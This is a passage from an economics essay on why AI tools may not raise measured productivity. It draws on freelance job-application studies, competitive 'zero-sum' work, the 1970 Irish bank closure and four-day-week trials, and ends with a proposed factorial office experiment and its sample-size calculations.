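### What a careful letter told employers

Economists call a cover letter a signal, meaning something visible that people use to infer a quality they can't see. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal is informative when it is easier for good candidates to produce than for poor ones.

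Suppose a job is worth $100 to whoever gets it, and a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's chance of getting it by 40 percentage points. The letter is then worth $40 to the applicant. A capable programmer understands the job quickly and spends $20 worth of time on the letter. A weak programmer would need $60 worth of time to sound as convincing, and so doesn't write one. The employer can tell them apart, even if nothing in the letter helps with the job.

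If AI halves both costs, to $10 and $30, both programmers send a tailored letter. The average letter is better, but the employer can no longer tell from the letters who is capable.

### Freelance programmers before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers on the site receive about 60 applications within a few minutes and struggle to tell who is good. The study covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small programming jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out about halfway through this period. In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's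 profile.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had an AI model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post. A proposal got no credit if it repeated another by the same worker almost word for word. In a small check, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other. On a scale from 0 to 18, the average proposal scored 5.2 before ChatGPT and 7.5 in the last four months of the data. Proposals from the site's own tool averaged 11.9.

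Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where the average winning bid was $113. Employers had good reason to care about tailoring, because workers who spent longer on a proposal were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the last four months, the same improvement was worth about $15, and tailoring no longer predicted how well the job went. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, the ones that took the least time were the most tailored.

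| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Share of jobs filled, compared with before | 100% | 97% |
| Success rate of an application, compared with before | 100% | 45% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives the total time applicants spent on each job, which rose from about 43 minutes to about 68. Each application took roughly a quarter less time, but applicants together spent 60 percent more time competing for about the same amount of work. These totals are rough because the researchers could time only 60 percent of the earlier applications and 76 percent of the later ones, and the later timings come from the last four months. AI may not explain the whole increase, because workers who had never won a job on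 the site sent 21 percent of applications after ChatGPT, up from 13 percent.

AI also changed how programmers do the jobs, so the data can't isolate the effect of proposals becoming less informative. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals gave employers no information, with everything else unchanged. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The share of jobs filled barely moved, from 40.9 to 40.2 percent. The average winning bid fell by about $5, so employers lost nothing overall despite hiring weaker workers. Workers' total benefit from the market fell by 4 percent, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

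### What employers used instead

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site's writing tool over a shorter period, January to September 2023, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans had the tool, so the researchers could compare changes in their letters with changes in other workers' letters. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's words matched the job post's.

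The tool made letters match the job posts more closely, and workers who had written generic letters improved most. But the link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52 percent after the launch. It weakened by 36 percent even for letters that workers wrote without the site's tool. Employers gave 22 percent more weight to a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, and this favours established workers over newcomers. The researchers found no change in pay or in the shares of jobs that employers filled and workers completed.

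They also saw no large rise in applications, possibly because the site limits how many each member can send, from 6 a month on the free plan to 100 on the cheapest plan with the tool. Galdin and Silbert found a rise over a longer period. LinkedIn, where many people look for ordinary jobs, reported 45 percent more applications in 2025 than a year earlier.

### Twice as many letters for the same jobs

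Suppose 100 people are looking for work and ten employers have one job each. Each applicant spends an hour writing one letter, so each job gets ten letters, and employers spend ten minutes reading each one. AI then halves the time it takes to write a letter, and applicants use the time saved to send a second one.

| | Nobody uses AI | One applicant uses AI | Everyone uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 100 | 101 | 200 |
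| Hours spent writing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hours spent reading | 17 | 17 | 33 |
| Jobs filled | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI user's chance of a job | | about 18% | 10% |

The first person to use AI raises their chance from 10 to about 18 percent. Once everyone uses it, each person's chance is 10 percent again. They would save 50 hours in total if they all went back to sending one letter, but anyone who did so alone would have only about a 5 percent chance. In the earlier formula, *v*, the value of the work that fills the freed time, is close to 1 for the first user and 0 for the whole group.

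AI has doubled the number of application letters people write per hour, which a study of letter writing would record as a large gain. Applicants' time is mostly unpaid and is not counted in productivity figures. Employers pay the people who read the letters, so the only change in measured productivity would be a small fall.

### Turner's argument

This is competitive work, like the sales calls of the two rival insurers. In *The Zero-Sum Economy* (2018), Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, argued that a growing share of all activity only moves income from one person to another in this way. His examples include cyber criminals and the experts who fight them, tax accountants and tax officials, much financial trading, and advertising that builds one brand at another's expense. He expects such work to grow as machines take over the production of goods, because people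 no longer needed there will compete for the income.

Turner concedes that the amount of competitive work is hard to measure, since many jobs mix it with work that creates something. As evidence that it has grown, he cites the rise of financial and business services from 15 to 18 percent of American jobs over 20 years. But those services include bookkeeping and payroll, which companies would need even without rivals, so the figures are consistent with his argument but don't establish it.

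Turner used the argument in a lecture the same year, *Capitalism in the age of robots*, to explain why productivity growth was slow despite rapid technical progress. But competitive work does not always lower measured productivity. His slides include a small model of farmers, criminals and police in which measured productivity rises by 25 percent and nobody is better off. One set of numbers that gives this result starts with 100 farmers who each grow one unit of food. Better tools let 50 of them grow all 100 units. Of the other 50, 25 become thieves and 25 become police officers, each paid one unit. Statisticians count 100 units of food and 25 of policing, so output per person rises by a quarter, but people have no more food and are no safer.

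Legal fees count towards national output when a divorcing couple pay them, because they are household spending. When two companies hire more lawyers to sue each other, the fees are a cost of making their products, and national output does not rise. Most competitive office work is of this second type, so if AI speeds it up on both sides, the national figures should show little or no gain.

A single firm's accounts may also fail to show gains from AI. A company that makes better sales pitches with AI wins customers only while its rivals are slower to adopt it. Most firms in the executives' survey used AI, so some executives may have seen no effect on sales because their competitors had improved too. The survey can't test this, and light use of AI is a simpler explanation for most firms.

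### Hospitals and insurers

In American medical billing, both sides already use AI. Many insurers require a hospital or doctor to get approval, called prior authorisation, before giving certain treatments. According to Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), hospitals use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort and assess them. The report cites a 2024 paper in *Health Affairs Scholar* which estimated that each round of this process costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, a total of $60 to $80. If AI halved the cost on both sides and the number of rounds doubled, the total cost would stay the same.

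The institute concluded that AI may have cut costs for individual organisations but had not cut them for the system as a whole. It based this largely on a January 2026 workshop with executives, investors and officials, several of whom described "bot wars" in which automated messages multiply. Their accounts are plausible, but nobody at the workshop gave a count of rounds before and after AI, so the cost per round is much better established than the increase in rounds.

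Hospitals also use AI to record patients' visits in more detail, and a fuller record can justify a higher charge. The institute estimates that this saves each doctor about two hours a year. At one hospital group, monthly revenue rose by $1,004 for each doctor or other provider, but that figure comes from a report on customers of Suki, a company that sells such a tool. Some insurers have responded with algorithms that lower the charges again. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the claim that AI drives up charges unsubstantiated, and points out that patients are getting older and that hospitals have a legal duty to bill correctly. Both the association, which represents hospitals, and the insurers complaining about the charges have a financial interest in the dispute. Even if every new charge is correct, a patient who gets the same care as before doesn't benefit directly.

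### Competitive work that is also useful

Competition often produces information that people need. An advertisement may take customers from a rival and also tell them about a product they didn't know existed. Prior authorisation may prevent wasteful treatment. The institute cites estimates that it reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent, though some of the savings may come from care that patients needed.

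Matching the right person to a job is valuable even if the number of jobs stays the same. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued the ability of the top fifth of workers at $108 on average, and that of the bottom fifth at minus $39, a difference larger than the average payment for the job. My example of 100 applicants leaves this out because it assumes that employers always choose equally well. Extra letters would be useful if they helped employers find better people, but if they made good candidates harder to spot, they would do more harm than taking up reading time.

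AI makes an application letter less informative when it helps weak candidates catch up, but more informative when it mainly removes an obstacle for strong ones. In the experiments reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with or without ChatGPT, and evaluators judged their expertise. On average, evaluators' errors grew by 4 to 9 percent when the writers had ChatGPT. But evaluators became more accurate about writers from countries where English is not the main language, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them much more than the others. For example, an engineer who knows the subject but writes poor English can use it to show that knowledge.

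Galdin and Silbert similarly distinguish writing to persuade from writing to inform. An employer who uses AI to describe a job more fully has no reason to mislead anyone, and a clearer description saves everyone time. The same may apply to prior authorisation. The health company Optum reported 88 percent fewer appeals in a Cleveland Clinic pilot of its system for automating drug approval requests. Optum was describing its own product, but a tool that shows both sides what the rules require could plausibly end disputes that two opposing tools would prolong.

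### Why nobody has to feel useless

Graeber's theory depends on workers seeing no point in their jobs, but Turner's does not. Turner's example is a gifted fundraiser who believes in a charity and increases its share of donations. The fundraiser is proud of the work, and the charity is right to pay for it, but the money may have come from another charity with an equally devoted fundraiser. Graeber's goons, whom employers often need only because their rivals have them, do similar work, but he counted their jobs as bullshit only if they thought so themselves.

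Surveys of useless jobs can easily miss competitive work, because the person who sends a second application and the recruiter who reads it both have good reasons to do so.

The two kinds of wasted work also need different remedies. A company can drop a report that nobody reads and lose nothing, but it would lose customers if it dropped its sales pitches. A trial inside one firm would therefore make the pitches look valuable unless it also tracked the firm's rivals. Saving the hours spent on pitches takes a rule that binds all competitors at once, such as Freelancer.com's limit on applications.

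## What happened when office work stopped

Graeber's 2013 essay suggested judging work by what would happen if a whole class of workers disappeared, rather than by those workers' own opinions. He thought losing nurses, refuse collectors or mechanics would be an immediate catastrophe, but he could not see how humanity would suffer without private equity executives, lobbyists or telemarketers.

Asking what would happen if a whole profession stopped work is in one respect better than asking what would happen if one company cut those jobs, because it accounts for competition between companies. If every telemarketer vanished, no company would lose customers to a rival that still had them. The question is less helpful for predicting gains from AI, which depend on what an extra hour of work adds. A country can't do without nurses, but one more nurse on a quiet ward may add little. Similarly, a profession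 that everyone would miss may have no good use for the hours a tool frees.

### Ireland without its main banks

Most of Ireland's bank staff stopped working in 1970, which is rare for a whole profession. On 1 May a dispute closed the Associated Banks, which had 640 branches and about 60 percent of the country's bank deposits, according to Krueger (2018) in *Money and Credit*. They reopened on 17 November. A few smaller banks and the Post Office Savings Bank stayed open, but the smaller banks had few branches, mostly in Dublin, and the post office did not offer full current accounts.

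A cheque is an instruction to a bank to pay someone. Normally the recipient deposits it and gets the money within days. During the closure people kept writing cheques that the banks could not process, so each cheque became an IOU with no due date.

Cheques also kept cash moving. Most factories paid wages in banknotes, which they usually got from the bank. Shops took in more notes than they needed and had nowhere safe to put them, so a factory would write a shop a cheque in exchange for notes and use them to pay its workers. The workers spent the notes in shops, and the cycle repeated. Each time, the shop was left with another cheque that it could not yet collect.

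According to the Irish central bank's survey, most cheques stayed with the first person who received them, but people passed on some from well-known firms. Krueger points out that these may have mattered a lot. If one cheque in ten was used for nine payments and the others for one each, that tenth would account for half of all payments.

While the banks were closed, pubs and shops had to judge whose cheques were good. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) quotes John Dempsey, who ran a pub near Dublin. He held cheques for thousands of pounds, but accepted them only from regulars. Common Dreams (2015) reports that 11,000 pubs and 12,000 shops stood in for the banks. The economist Antoin Murphy, who wrote the classic study of the closure, *Money in an Economy without Banks* (1978), thought this worked because people knew so much about one another's ability to pay.

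### What the closure cost

The economy kept going, and the Confederation of Irish Industry heard of no firm that had to stop production because of the dispute. Later writers summarise Murphy's findings on retail sales differently. Norman and Zimmerman say he found no evidence of harm, while Krueger reports significant falls in two months out of seven. *Banks and the Economy* (Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, 2026) says sales fell significantly below what Murphy would otherwise have expected. Krueger's version is the most specific and shows how the same results could look both mild and significant. Economic growth was weak during the closure, but a strike in the cement industry also held back construction.

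Krueger and Norman and Zimmerman describe what happened to the banks' various jobs:

| The banks' job | Who did it during the closure | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying cash for wages | Shops, pubs and firms' own staff | 60 percent of firms had to divert staff to handling their finances |
| Judging who could pay | Shopkeepers and publicans | Most firms had more bad debts than usual |
| Lending for investment | Few others | Almost a fifth of manufacturers and about a fifth of retailers cut or delayed projects |
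| Settling payments | Nobody, for most cheques | A backlog that took until February 1971 to clear |
| Detecting cheque fraud | Almost nobody | Police were investigating 750 cases in February 1971, ten times the normal number |
| Keeping deeds and certificates | Nobody, since they were in the vaults | Some property sales stalled |

Much of the work therefore moved to people outside the banks. One builder said he employed ten people but would have hired 30 without the dispute, and that he spent Wednesday to Friday each week getting the money together for wages. Suppose a branch with eight clerks closes, which removes 320 hours of work a week. If 100 local businesses each spend four hours a week finding cash and storing cheques, they use 400 hours. The bank saves on wages and the shops sell as much as before, so someone who looked only at sales would conclude that the clerks had been useless,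 even though people in the town now work 80 more hours a week in total.

The substitute system also depended on the banks coming back. A shopkeeper accepted a cheque in June because a bank would eventually collect the money. About 60 percent of the retailers surveyed said they would have stopped taking cheques after a time, or weren't sure they would have continued, if the closure had gone on much longer. Krueger explains that the risk grew as cheques accumulated. A plumber's employee may trust the plumber, but the more cheques the plumber collects from customers, the more the employee's pay depends on whether those customers can pay. He thinks people would eventually have bought and sold less to protect themselves. Since the banks reopened first, nobody knows how soon that would have happened.

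When the banks reopened, Norman and Zimmerman put the uncleared cheques at over £3,000 million. Krueger gives £5,000 million, almost three times Ireland's annual output. Many customers had written cheques they could not cover, and the banks granted overdrafts so that more of them would clear. Lending to the private sector rose by about 21 percent between February 1970 and April 1971. Losses were modest partly because the banks cleared the cheques and arranged the overdrafts after they reopened.

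Some bank work may still have been unnecessary. Local publicans seem to have judged their regulars' credit well, so a bank that did the same checks on the same people may have added little. But the closure stopped useful and useless work together, so the national results show only the combined effect.

An earlier closure looks worse. Horgan and colleagues studied a dispute that shut more than 99 percent of Ireland's commercial bank branches for three months in 1966. The economy grew by 0.8 percent that year, although two forecasts had predicted 3.5 and 3.8 percent. In the quarter when the closure began, output fell in 26 of 47 industries, mostly because each worker produced less. The food company Batchelors had five people working full-time to cash cheques around the country. Other strikes also took place that year, and growth can miss forecasts for many reasons. But people also gained practice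 in 1966, which may be one reason the 1970 closure went fairly well. Dempsey trusted his regulars in 1970 because none of their cheques had bounced after the previous closure.

### Four-day weeks

Bank staff stopped doing work that their customers wanted. In trials of a four-day week, firms choose which work to drop, so they are more likely to find pointless tasks.

The British pilot ran from June to December 2022 with 61 organisations and about 2,900 workers. Employers had to keep everyone on full pay and give them a "meaningful" cut in hours (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, *The results are in*, 2023). For two months beforehand, the organisations got workshops, coaching and advice from others that had already shortened their week. Some then closed on Fridays, while others staggered the days off. At one marketing agency, pairs of people with similar skills covered for each other.

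The researchers collected figures on revenue, staff numbers, resignations, hiring and absence, and surveyed workers about their health and daily lives. They had no common measure of productivity, because the organisations kept such different records. The main results for the employers were:

| Measure | Organisations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, start of the trial to its end | 23 | +1.4% |
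| Revenue, compared with a similar earlier period | 24 others | +35% |
| Number of employees | 34 | −1.3% |
| Employers' rating of the effect on productivity, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive) | not stated | 7.5 |

The 35 percent increase is weak evidence about the effect of shorter hours. For most organisations the earlier period was the second half of 2021, and a firm can grow by a third in a year for many reasons. The 1.4 percent figure is more informative. Workers said their average week fell from 38 hours to 34, not the 32 that a four-day week implies, partly because some still worked on their day off. If revenue rose by 1.4 percent while hours per person fell from 38 to 34, revenue per hour rose by about 13 percent. This estimate is rough because the revenue and the hours come from different groups of organisations. Lewis and colleagues also did not correct revenue for price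 changes, and British prices were rising fast in 2022. If these firms' prices rose by 5 percent during the trial, the gain in revenue per hour would be about 8 percent.

A larger study followed in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that the sociologist Wen Fan and her colleagues studied 2,896 people at 141 organisations in six countries, including Britain. The organisations spent about eight weeks cutting time-wasting activities such as unnecessary meetings, aiming to produce as much in 80 percent of the hours. Six months later, workers reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better health. Twelve organisations that kept their normal hours did not show the same improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being*.

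The study did not analyse company-wide productivity. Fan notes that more than 90 percent of the organisations kept the shorter week, which she takes as a sign that they were not worried about profits. In Britain, 54 of the 61 still had it about a year after the pilot, and 31 had made it permanent, according to NYSSCPA's *Most companies participating in four-day work week pilot have stuck with that* (2024). These decisions are better evidence than the managers' ratings, since an owner who was losing money would probably have gone back to five days.

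But these were organisations that expected a shorter week to work. Seventy signed up for the British pilot and nine withdrew before it began, most often because they felt unprepared. The organisations in the larger study's comparison group had also been interested but did not take part, as Fan told Gizmodo in *New study bolsters public health case for a four-day work week*. Whatever stopped them, such as a bad year or a sceptical manager, may also have affected how their staff felt. Workers who hoped to keep the extra day off also had a reason to give favourable answers. Fan and her colleagues call for randomised trials.

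The British firms were also small, and two thirds had 25 or fewer employees. Graeber expected to find pointless work mainly in large organisations. If small firms can drop a tenth of their hours without losing revenue, a large bank might be able to drop more. But small firms may find it easier to reorganise, because fewer people have to agree.

### Why the same output in fewer hours is ambiguous

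These trials appear to measure *v*, the value of an extra hour, by cutting hours. If a firm cuts four hours per person each week and produces as much as before, those hours seem to have added nothing. A tool that freed another four hours would then add nothing either, unless people went home. This would strongly support the work explanation.

However, the firms also reorganised during the trials, so the results don't show how useful the old hours were. Suppose two agencies each have ten people working 38 hours a week, and both cancel a weekly four-hour meeting. The first agency's meeting decided nothing. The second's settled who would do what, which a shared list now does in a few minutes. Both agencies go from 380 hours a week to about 340 with the same revenue. The first has dropped a pointless task, as Graeber would expect, while the second has found a faster way to do a necessary one,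 as the implementation explanation predicts.

Output could also hold steady because people work harder. The economist Pedro Gomes told Scientific American that rested people make fewer mistakes and work more intensely. Or staff may put off work that nobody will miss for a while, such as training a new colleague or updating client files. Revenue over six months would look the same in all these cases. To tell the two agencies apart, someone would have to cancel the meeting without replacing it.

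### Work that resembles insurance

Some work has no visible result until something goes wrong. The 1970 closure put out of reach, among other records, the register of who owned certain British government bonds, which was in the Bank of Ireland's vaults. Without it, the British Treasury could not be sure whom to pay. One bondholder wrote that he faced a summons because he could not pay the tax on his house without the interest. Officials considered paying holders through the embassy in Dublin or bringing the register to England. On an ordinary day, a clerk who kept such a register up to date could easily have thought that nobody would notice if the work stopped.

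Compliance checks, backups and maintenance are similar. Suppose a check costs an office $50,000 a year and prevents a $2 million loss that would otherwise have a 5 percent chance of happening each year. The check is worth $100,000 a year on average, twice its cost. If the office drops it for six months, there is about a 97.5 percent chance that nothing happens, in which case the office will report that it saved $25,000 at no cost. Over ten years without the check, the chance of at least one loss is about 40 percent.

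One office would have to skip the check for 59 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a loss, but 59 offices would need only one year. Adding offices can therefore make up for a short trial when losses are rare and independent, but not when damage builds up slowly. A thousand offices that stop repairing their roofs in May may all be dry in September, and a missing record may do no harm until a customer sues five years later.

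This makes it hard to tell pointless work from work that insures against a loss, and a manager can defend almost any form by saying that someone may need it one day. That claim is worth taking seriously if the manager can name the loss the form prevents and say roughly how often it occurs, since it is then possible to check other offices' records for such losses.

### What a sound removal test needs

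A removal test is better evidence than a worker's opinion, but only if chance decides which work stops. If managers choose, they will drop tasks they already know are useless, and the results will make the remaining work look just as easy to drop. They may also protect tasks that justify their own staff, as the executive in Simon's bank did. Disputes and financial crises are also poor tests, because they stop a lot of work at once and usually coincide with other troubles, such as Ireland's cement strike. An office could instead list its regular reports and stop a random half, using the other half to show what would have happened anyway.

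The follow-up has to last long enough for the harm to appear and for any backlog to be cleared. Most of the Irish frauds were small and came to light only when the banks began processing cheques again. If staff expect a report to return in three months, they may save up the data for it, as shopkeepers saved up cheques, and the hours they later spend catching up count against the time saved. For monthly paperwork, a year covers the annual accounts and any seasonal rush. For legal records or maintenance, no practical trial is long enough, and past claims and breakdowns are a better guide.

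Researchers also have to find out who takes over the work. If head office stops producing a weekly sales summary that took one person four hours, ten regional managers may each spend two hours compiling their own. Sales would not fall, and the company might conclude that it had saved four hours when it had lost 16. To detect this, researchers would need time records for the people who used to receive the summary, not just for its author. The work may also move outside the company, to customers who now have to phone for information they used to get by post. In Ireland, work moved from the banks to pubs, and the banks' accounts did not include the hours spent on it there.

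## An experiment that would separate the explanations

A trial could tell the explanations apart by stopping reports in some teams and training people to use an AI tool in an overlapping group of teams. Stopping a report shows whether anybody needed it, but not what its author could have done with the time. Training alone would measure whether people can save more time with the tool, leaving open whether the saved time is worth anything.

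### Why better use helps only if the freed hours have value

In the formula for the measured gain, *s* × *a* × *t* × *r* × *v* × *m*, training and new procedures mainly raise *a*, the share of suitable hours in which people use the tool. They may also raise *t*, the time it saves, and *r*, the share of freed time that goes into other work. In the earlier example, where people used the tool in 40 percent of suitable hours, training that raised use to 80 percent would double the gain from 1.2 to 2.4 percent. But if *v*, the value of the other work, is zero, the gain is zero with or without training.

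A trial that raises use can therefore estimate *v*. Suppose training frees another 5 percent of working hours, staff put 60 percent of those hours into other work, and the team's output rises by 1.5 percent. The other work took 3 percent of all hours, so an hour of it was worth half as much as an average hour, and *v* is 0.5. The implementation explanation predicts a *v* near 1, and the work explanation a *v* near 0.

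Suspending reports and meetings frees time without any tool, but the office loses whatever they were worth. If they took up a share *d* of all hours, and an hour spent on them was worth *u* average hours, output changes by

*d* × (*r* × *v* − *u*)

Suppose the suspended work took 5 percent of hours, and staff put 60 percent of the freed time into work of average value. If nobody needed the suspended work, output rises by 3 percent. If it was as valuable as other work, output falls by 2 percent, because the new work replaces only 60 percent of the lost output. If nobody needed it and the office has no other useful work to do, output stays the same.

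### Two random draws

The trial needs several hundred office teams of about ten people, all with the same AI tool. Half the teams, chosen at random, also get training and redesigned procedures, while the rest get only the licence. A separate random draw assigns half of all the teams to suspend half of their recurring reports and meetings, so a quarter of the teams get both changes and a quarter get neither.

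Statisticians call this a factorial trial. Every team counts in both comparisons, so one set of teams can answer two questions. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the method to farming experiments and describe a trial with a similar structure in British hospitals. Researchers randomly assigned about 130 NHS trusts, the bodies that run the hospitals, to receive either the usual or an improved audit report on their use of blood transfusions. They separately assigned the trusts' staff to receive either the usual or extra support. They measured the results on patients, who did not read the reports or attend any training.

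The experiment should randomly assign whole teams rather than individuals. In the Copilot trial, meetings may have stayed the same length because few of a participant's colleagues had the tool. Teams should be randomized within sets that do the same job at the same firm, so that the comparison groups don't differ by chance in the kind of work they do.

The trained teams get a short course, and then someone spends several weeks following their work from start to finish and removing delays. In a claims office, for example, clerks might start sending routine letters without waiting for a manager's approval. The person removing delays may change how staff produce a report but may not abolish it. Otherwise the trained teams would also be dropping work, and the researchers could not separate the two effects.

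Before the suspensions, every team lists its recurring reports and meetings, with the hours each takes and the people who receive or attend them. Managers can exclude items that the law or safety requires, but must give the reason in writing. In the teams chosen for suspension, a random half of the remaining items stops for a year. A team can restart a report if a recipient shows that stopping it is doing harm. The researchers still count that report as suspended in their analysis, because leaving it out would make the suspended reports look less useful than they were.

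### What to measure, and for how long

The researchers should choose a downstream outcome as the main measure before the draw. A claims office could use the number of claims settled correctly per paid hour, with an outsider rechecking a random sample without knowing which group each claim came from. A sales team could use sales minus refunds, and a personnel office could use the time it takes to fill a vacancy. Counts of documents or lines of code are poor substitutes, since AI raised the amount of code on GitHub far more than the number of releases.

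The researchers also collect the figures that would normally go into the company's accounts, such as revenue per hour. If correct settlements rise by 3 percent but the accounts show a rise of only 0.5 percent, *m* is about a sixth, which supports the measurement explanation.

Recipients of the suspended reports answer a survey after one month, three months and a year. The first question is whether they have missed anything, with no reports named. They are then asked about specific reports, including some that never stopped. If many recipients say they miss a report they still receive, their other complaints deserve less weight.

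People in every group also log how they use their time. A phone could prompt them a few times a week to choose what they are doing from a list that includes waiting, resting and checking AI's work. Choosing from a list is easier than estimating how long a task would have taken without AI, which METR's programmers got badly wrong. Staff could also rate the tasks that filled the freed time on Ghia and colleagues' pointlessness scale. Recipients need to keep the log too, in case they start compiling the missing figures themselves.

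The trial should last at least a year, as should any test of removing routine paperwork. Industrial AI lowered productivity at first in the American factories that McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied, so a three-month trial of redesigned procedures might show only the initial loss. The researchers should report results at three, six and twelve months and, if firms agree, after two years.

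### What each explanation predicts

Every team in the four groups has the tool, so comparing the groups can't show what the tool adds by itself. A firm that is still buying licences can add a fifth group of teams that get the tool a year later.

For the predictions below, suppose that where staff use the tool lightly, the licence alone frees 5 percent of their hours and training frees another 5 percent. In the measurement case, staff already use the tool as much as trained teams would, so the licence frees 10 percent and training adds nothing. Suspending half the reports and meetings frees 5 percent. Staff put 60 percent of all freed time into other work, which is of average value unless noted in the row. The first results column compares teams that have only the licence with teams still waiting for it. The other columns compare output with that of teams that have only the licence.

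| Situation in the office | Licence alone | Training and redesign | Suspension | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation: light use, and all the work is useful | +3% | +3% | −2% | +1% |
| Work: nobody needs the reports, and no useful work is waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work: freed time goes into extra reports until reports stop | 0 | 0 | +6% | +9% |
| Measurement: good use and useful work, but accounts miss most gains | +6% | 0 | −2% | −2% |
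| Mixed: light use, and nobody needs the reports | +3% | +3% | +3% | +6% |
| Mixed: light use, and both the reports and the other work are worth half the average | +1.5% | +1.5% | −1% | +0.5% |

These are changes in downstream outcomes. In the measurement case, accounts that recorded 15 percent of the 6 percent gain would show a gain of 0.9 percent.

The work explanation has two rows because it has two versions with different consequences. In the first, the office has run out of useful work, and the only way to gain is to pay for fewer hours. In the second, useful work is waiting, but reporting takes up any time people save. Suspending reports then frees both the time the reports took and the time the licence had already saved, so the gain is 6 percent rather than 3. Training then produces a gain too, because people can spend the hours it saves on useful work.

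If poor training left people using the tool no more than before, output would not change, whatever the value of the work. A finding of no change in output therefore counts as evidence for the work explanation only if the time log shows that the trained teams freed more hours and put them into other work.

Real offices will seldom match a row exactly, but researchers can use the log and the outcomes to estimate *r*, *v*, *u* and *m* for each type of office. If *v* were 0.8 in claims handling and 0.2 in head-office planning, for example, each side of the dispute would be right about a different kind of office.

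### Rival teams and firms

A trained sales team may win customers from an untrained one, and the table would then overstate the benefit to the economy. Suppose four insurers each have an office in the same town and sell 100 policies a month. One office gets the training and sells 106. If the extra customers would otherwise have bought from the other three, those offices sell 98 each, and the town's total is still 400.

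Comparing the trained office with its neighbours would show a gain of about 8 percent, although the office gained 6 percent and the town gained nothing. To avoid this error, the researchers need other towns where no office gets the training. Comparing the trained office with offices in those towns gives the gain to the firm, and comparing the towns' totals gives the gain to everyone. If the new customers had no insurance before, the town's total would be 406.

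*The Effects of Search Advertising on Competitors* describes an experiment of this kind. One company turned off its search advertisements, and the researchers also had data from a competitor that had not changed its own campaign. When the first company stopped advertising on searches for its own name, the competitor's advertisements for that name moved into the top position. Some of the first company's advertising had therefore kept a rival out of that position, which its own data alone would not have shown.

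Competing firms rarely share their sales figures, so this part of the trial suits markets where a regulator or trade body already collects them. It also works inside a single organisation where teams compete for a fixed sum, such as university departments applying for the same research fund. If trained departments write better applications, any extra money they win comes out of what the other departments would have received.

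### How many teams the trial needs

J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty, gives the standard formula for the size of a trial. For two equal groups, it comes to

teams per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*σ*/*δ*)²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of output across teams, and *δ* is the smallest gain the trial should be able to detect. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at the conventional 5 percent when there is no effect, and 0.84 gives the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of size *δ* if it exists.

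Suppose output per hour has a standard deviation of 10 percent across teams, after adjusting for each team's output before the trial. Detecting a 3 percent gain then takes 2 × 7.84 × (10/3)², or about 175 teams with training and 175 without. Detecting a 1.2 percent gain, which is what doubling use adds in the earlier example, takes about 1,090 in each group, more than six times as many.

The 10 percent figure depends on good records. If teams differ by 20 percent before the adjustment, the correlation between output before and during the trial has to be about 0.87 for the adjustment to reduce that to 10 percent. Without any adjustment, the trial would need four times as many teams. Collecting a year of records from before the draw is therefore much cheaper than recruiting more teams.

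The suspensions use the same 350 teams, which is enough to detect an average effect of 3 percent from each change. But the second version of the work explanation predicts an interaction, meaning that the effect of training depends on whether the reports continue. The average would then be misleading, because half the teams would gain 3 percent from training and the other half nothing, for an average of 1.5 percent.

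To detect an interaction, researchers subtract one difference from another, and each difference comes from only half the teams. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, shows that this doubles the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, compared with a single difference across all the teams. Bringing the standard error back down to that level takes four times the sample.

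| Effect to detect | Teams in each of the four groups | Teams in total |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain of 3% from training | 88 | 350 |
| Average gain of 1.2% from training | 545 | 2,180 |
| Interaction of 3 percentage points | 350 | 1,400 |
| Interaction of 1.2 percentage points | 2,180 | 8,720 |

The post's figure of 16 assumes an interaction half as large as the average effect, which Gelman considers a sensible default. A change from no gain to a 3 percent gain is therefore a favourable case. If training produced a 0.9 percent gain while the reports continued, the interaction would be 2.1 points and the trial would need roughly 2,800 teams. The research-methods blog Data Colada makes the same point about experiments in which a second factor weakens an effect without eliminating it.

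The experiment would also need more teams if some didn't cooperate. J-PAL calculates that if only half of the treated group takes up the treatment, and nobody in the other group does, the sample has to be four times as large. If half of the trained teams ignored their new procedures, the experiment would need 1,400 teams instead of 350.

### Why company pilots seldom settle the matter

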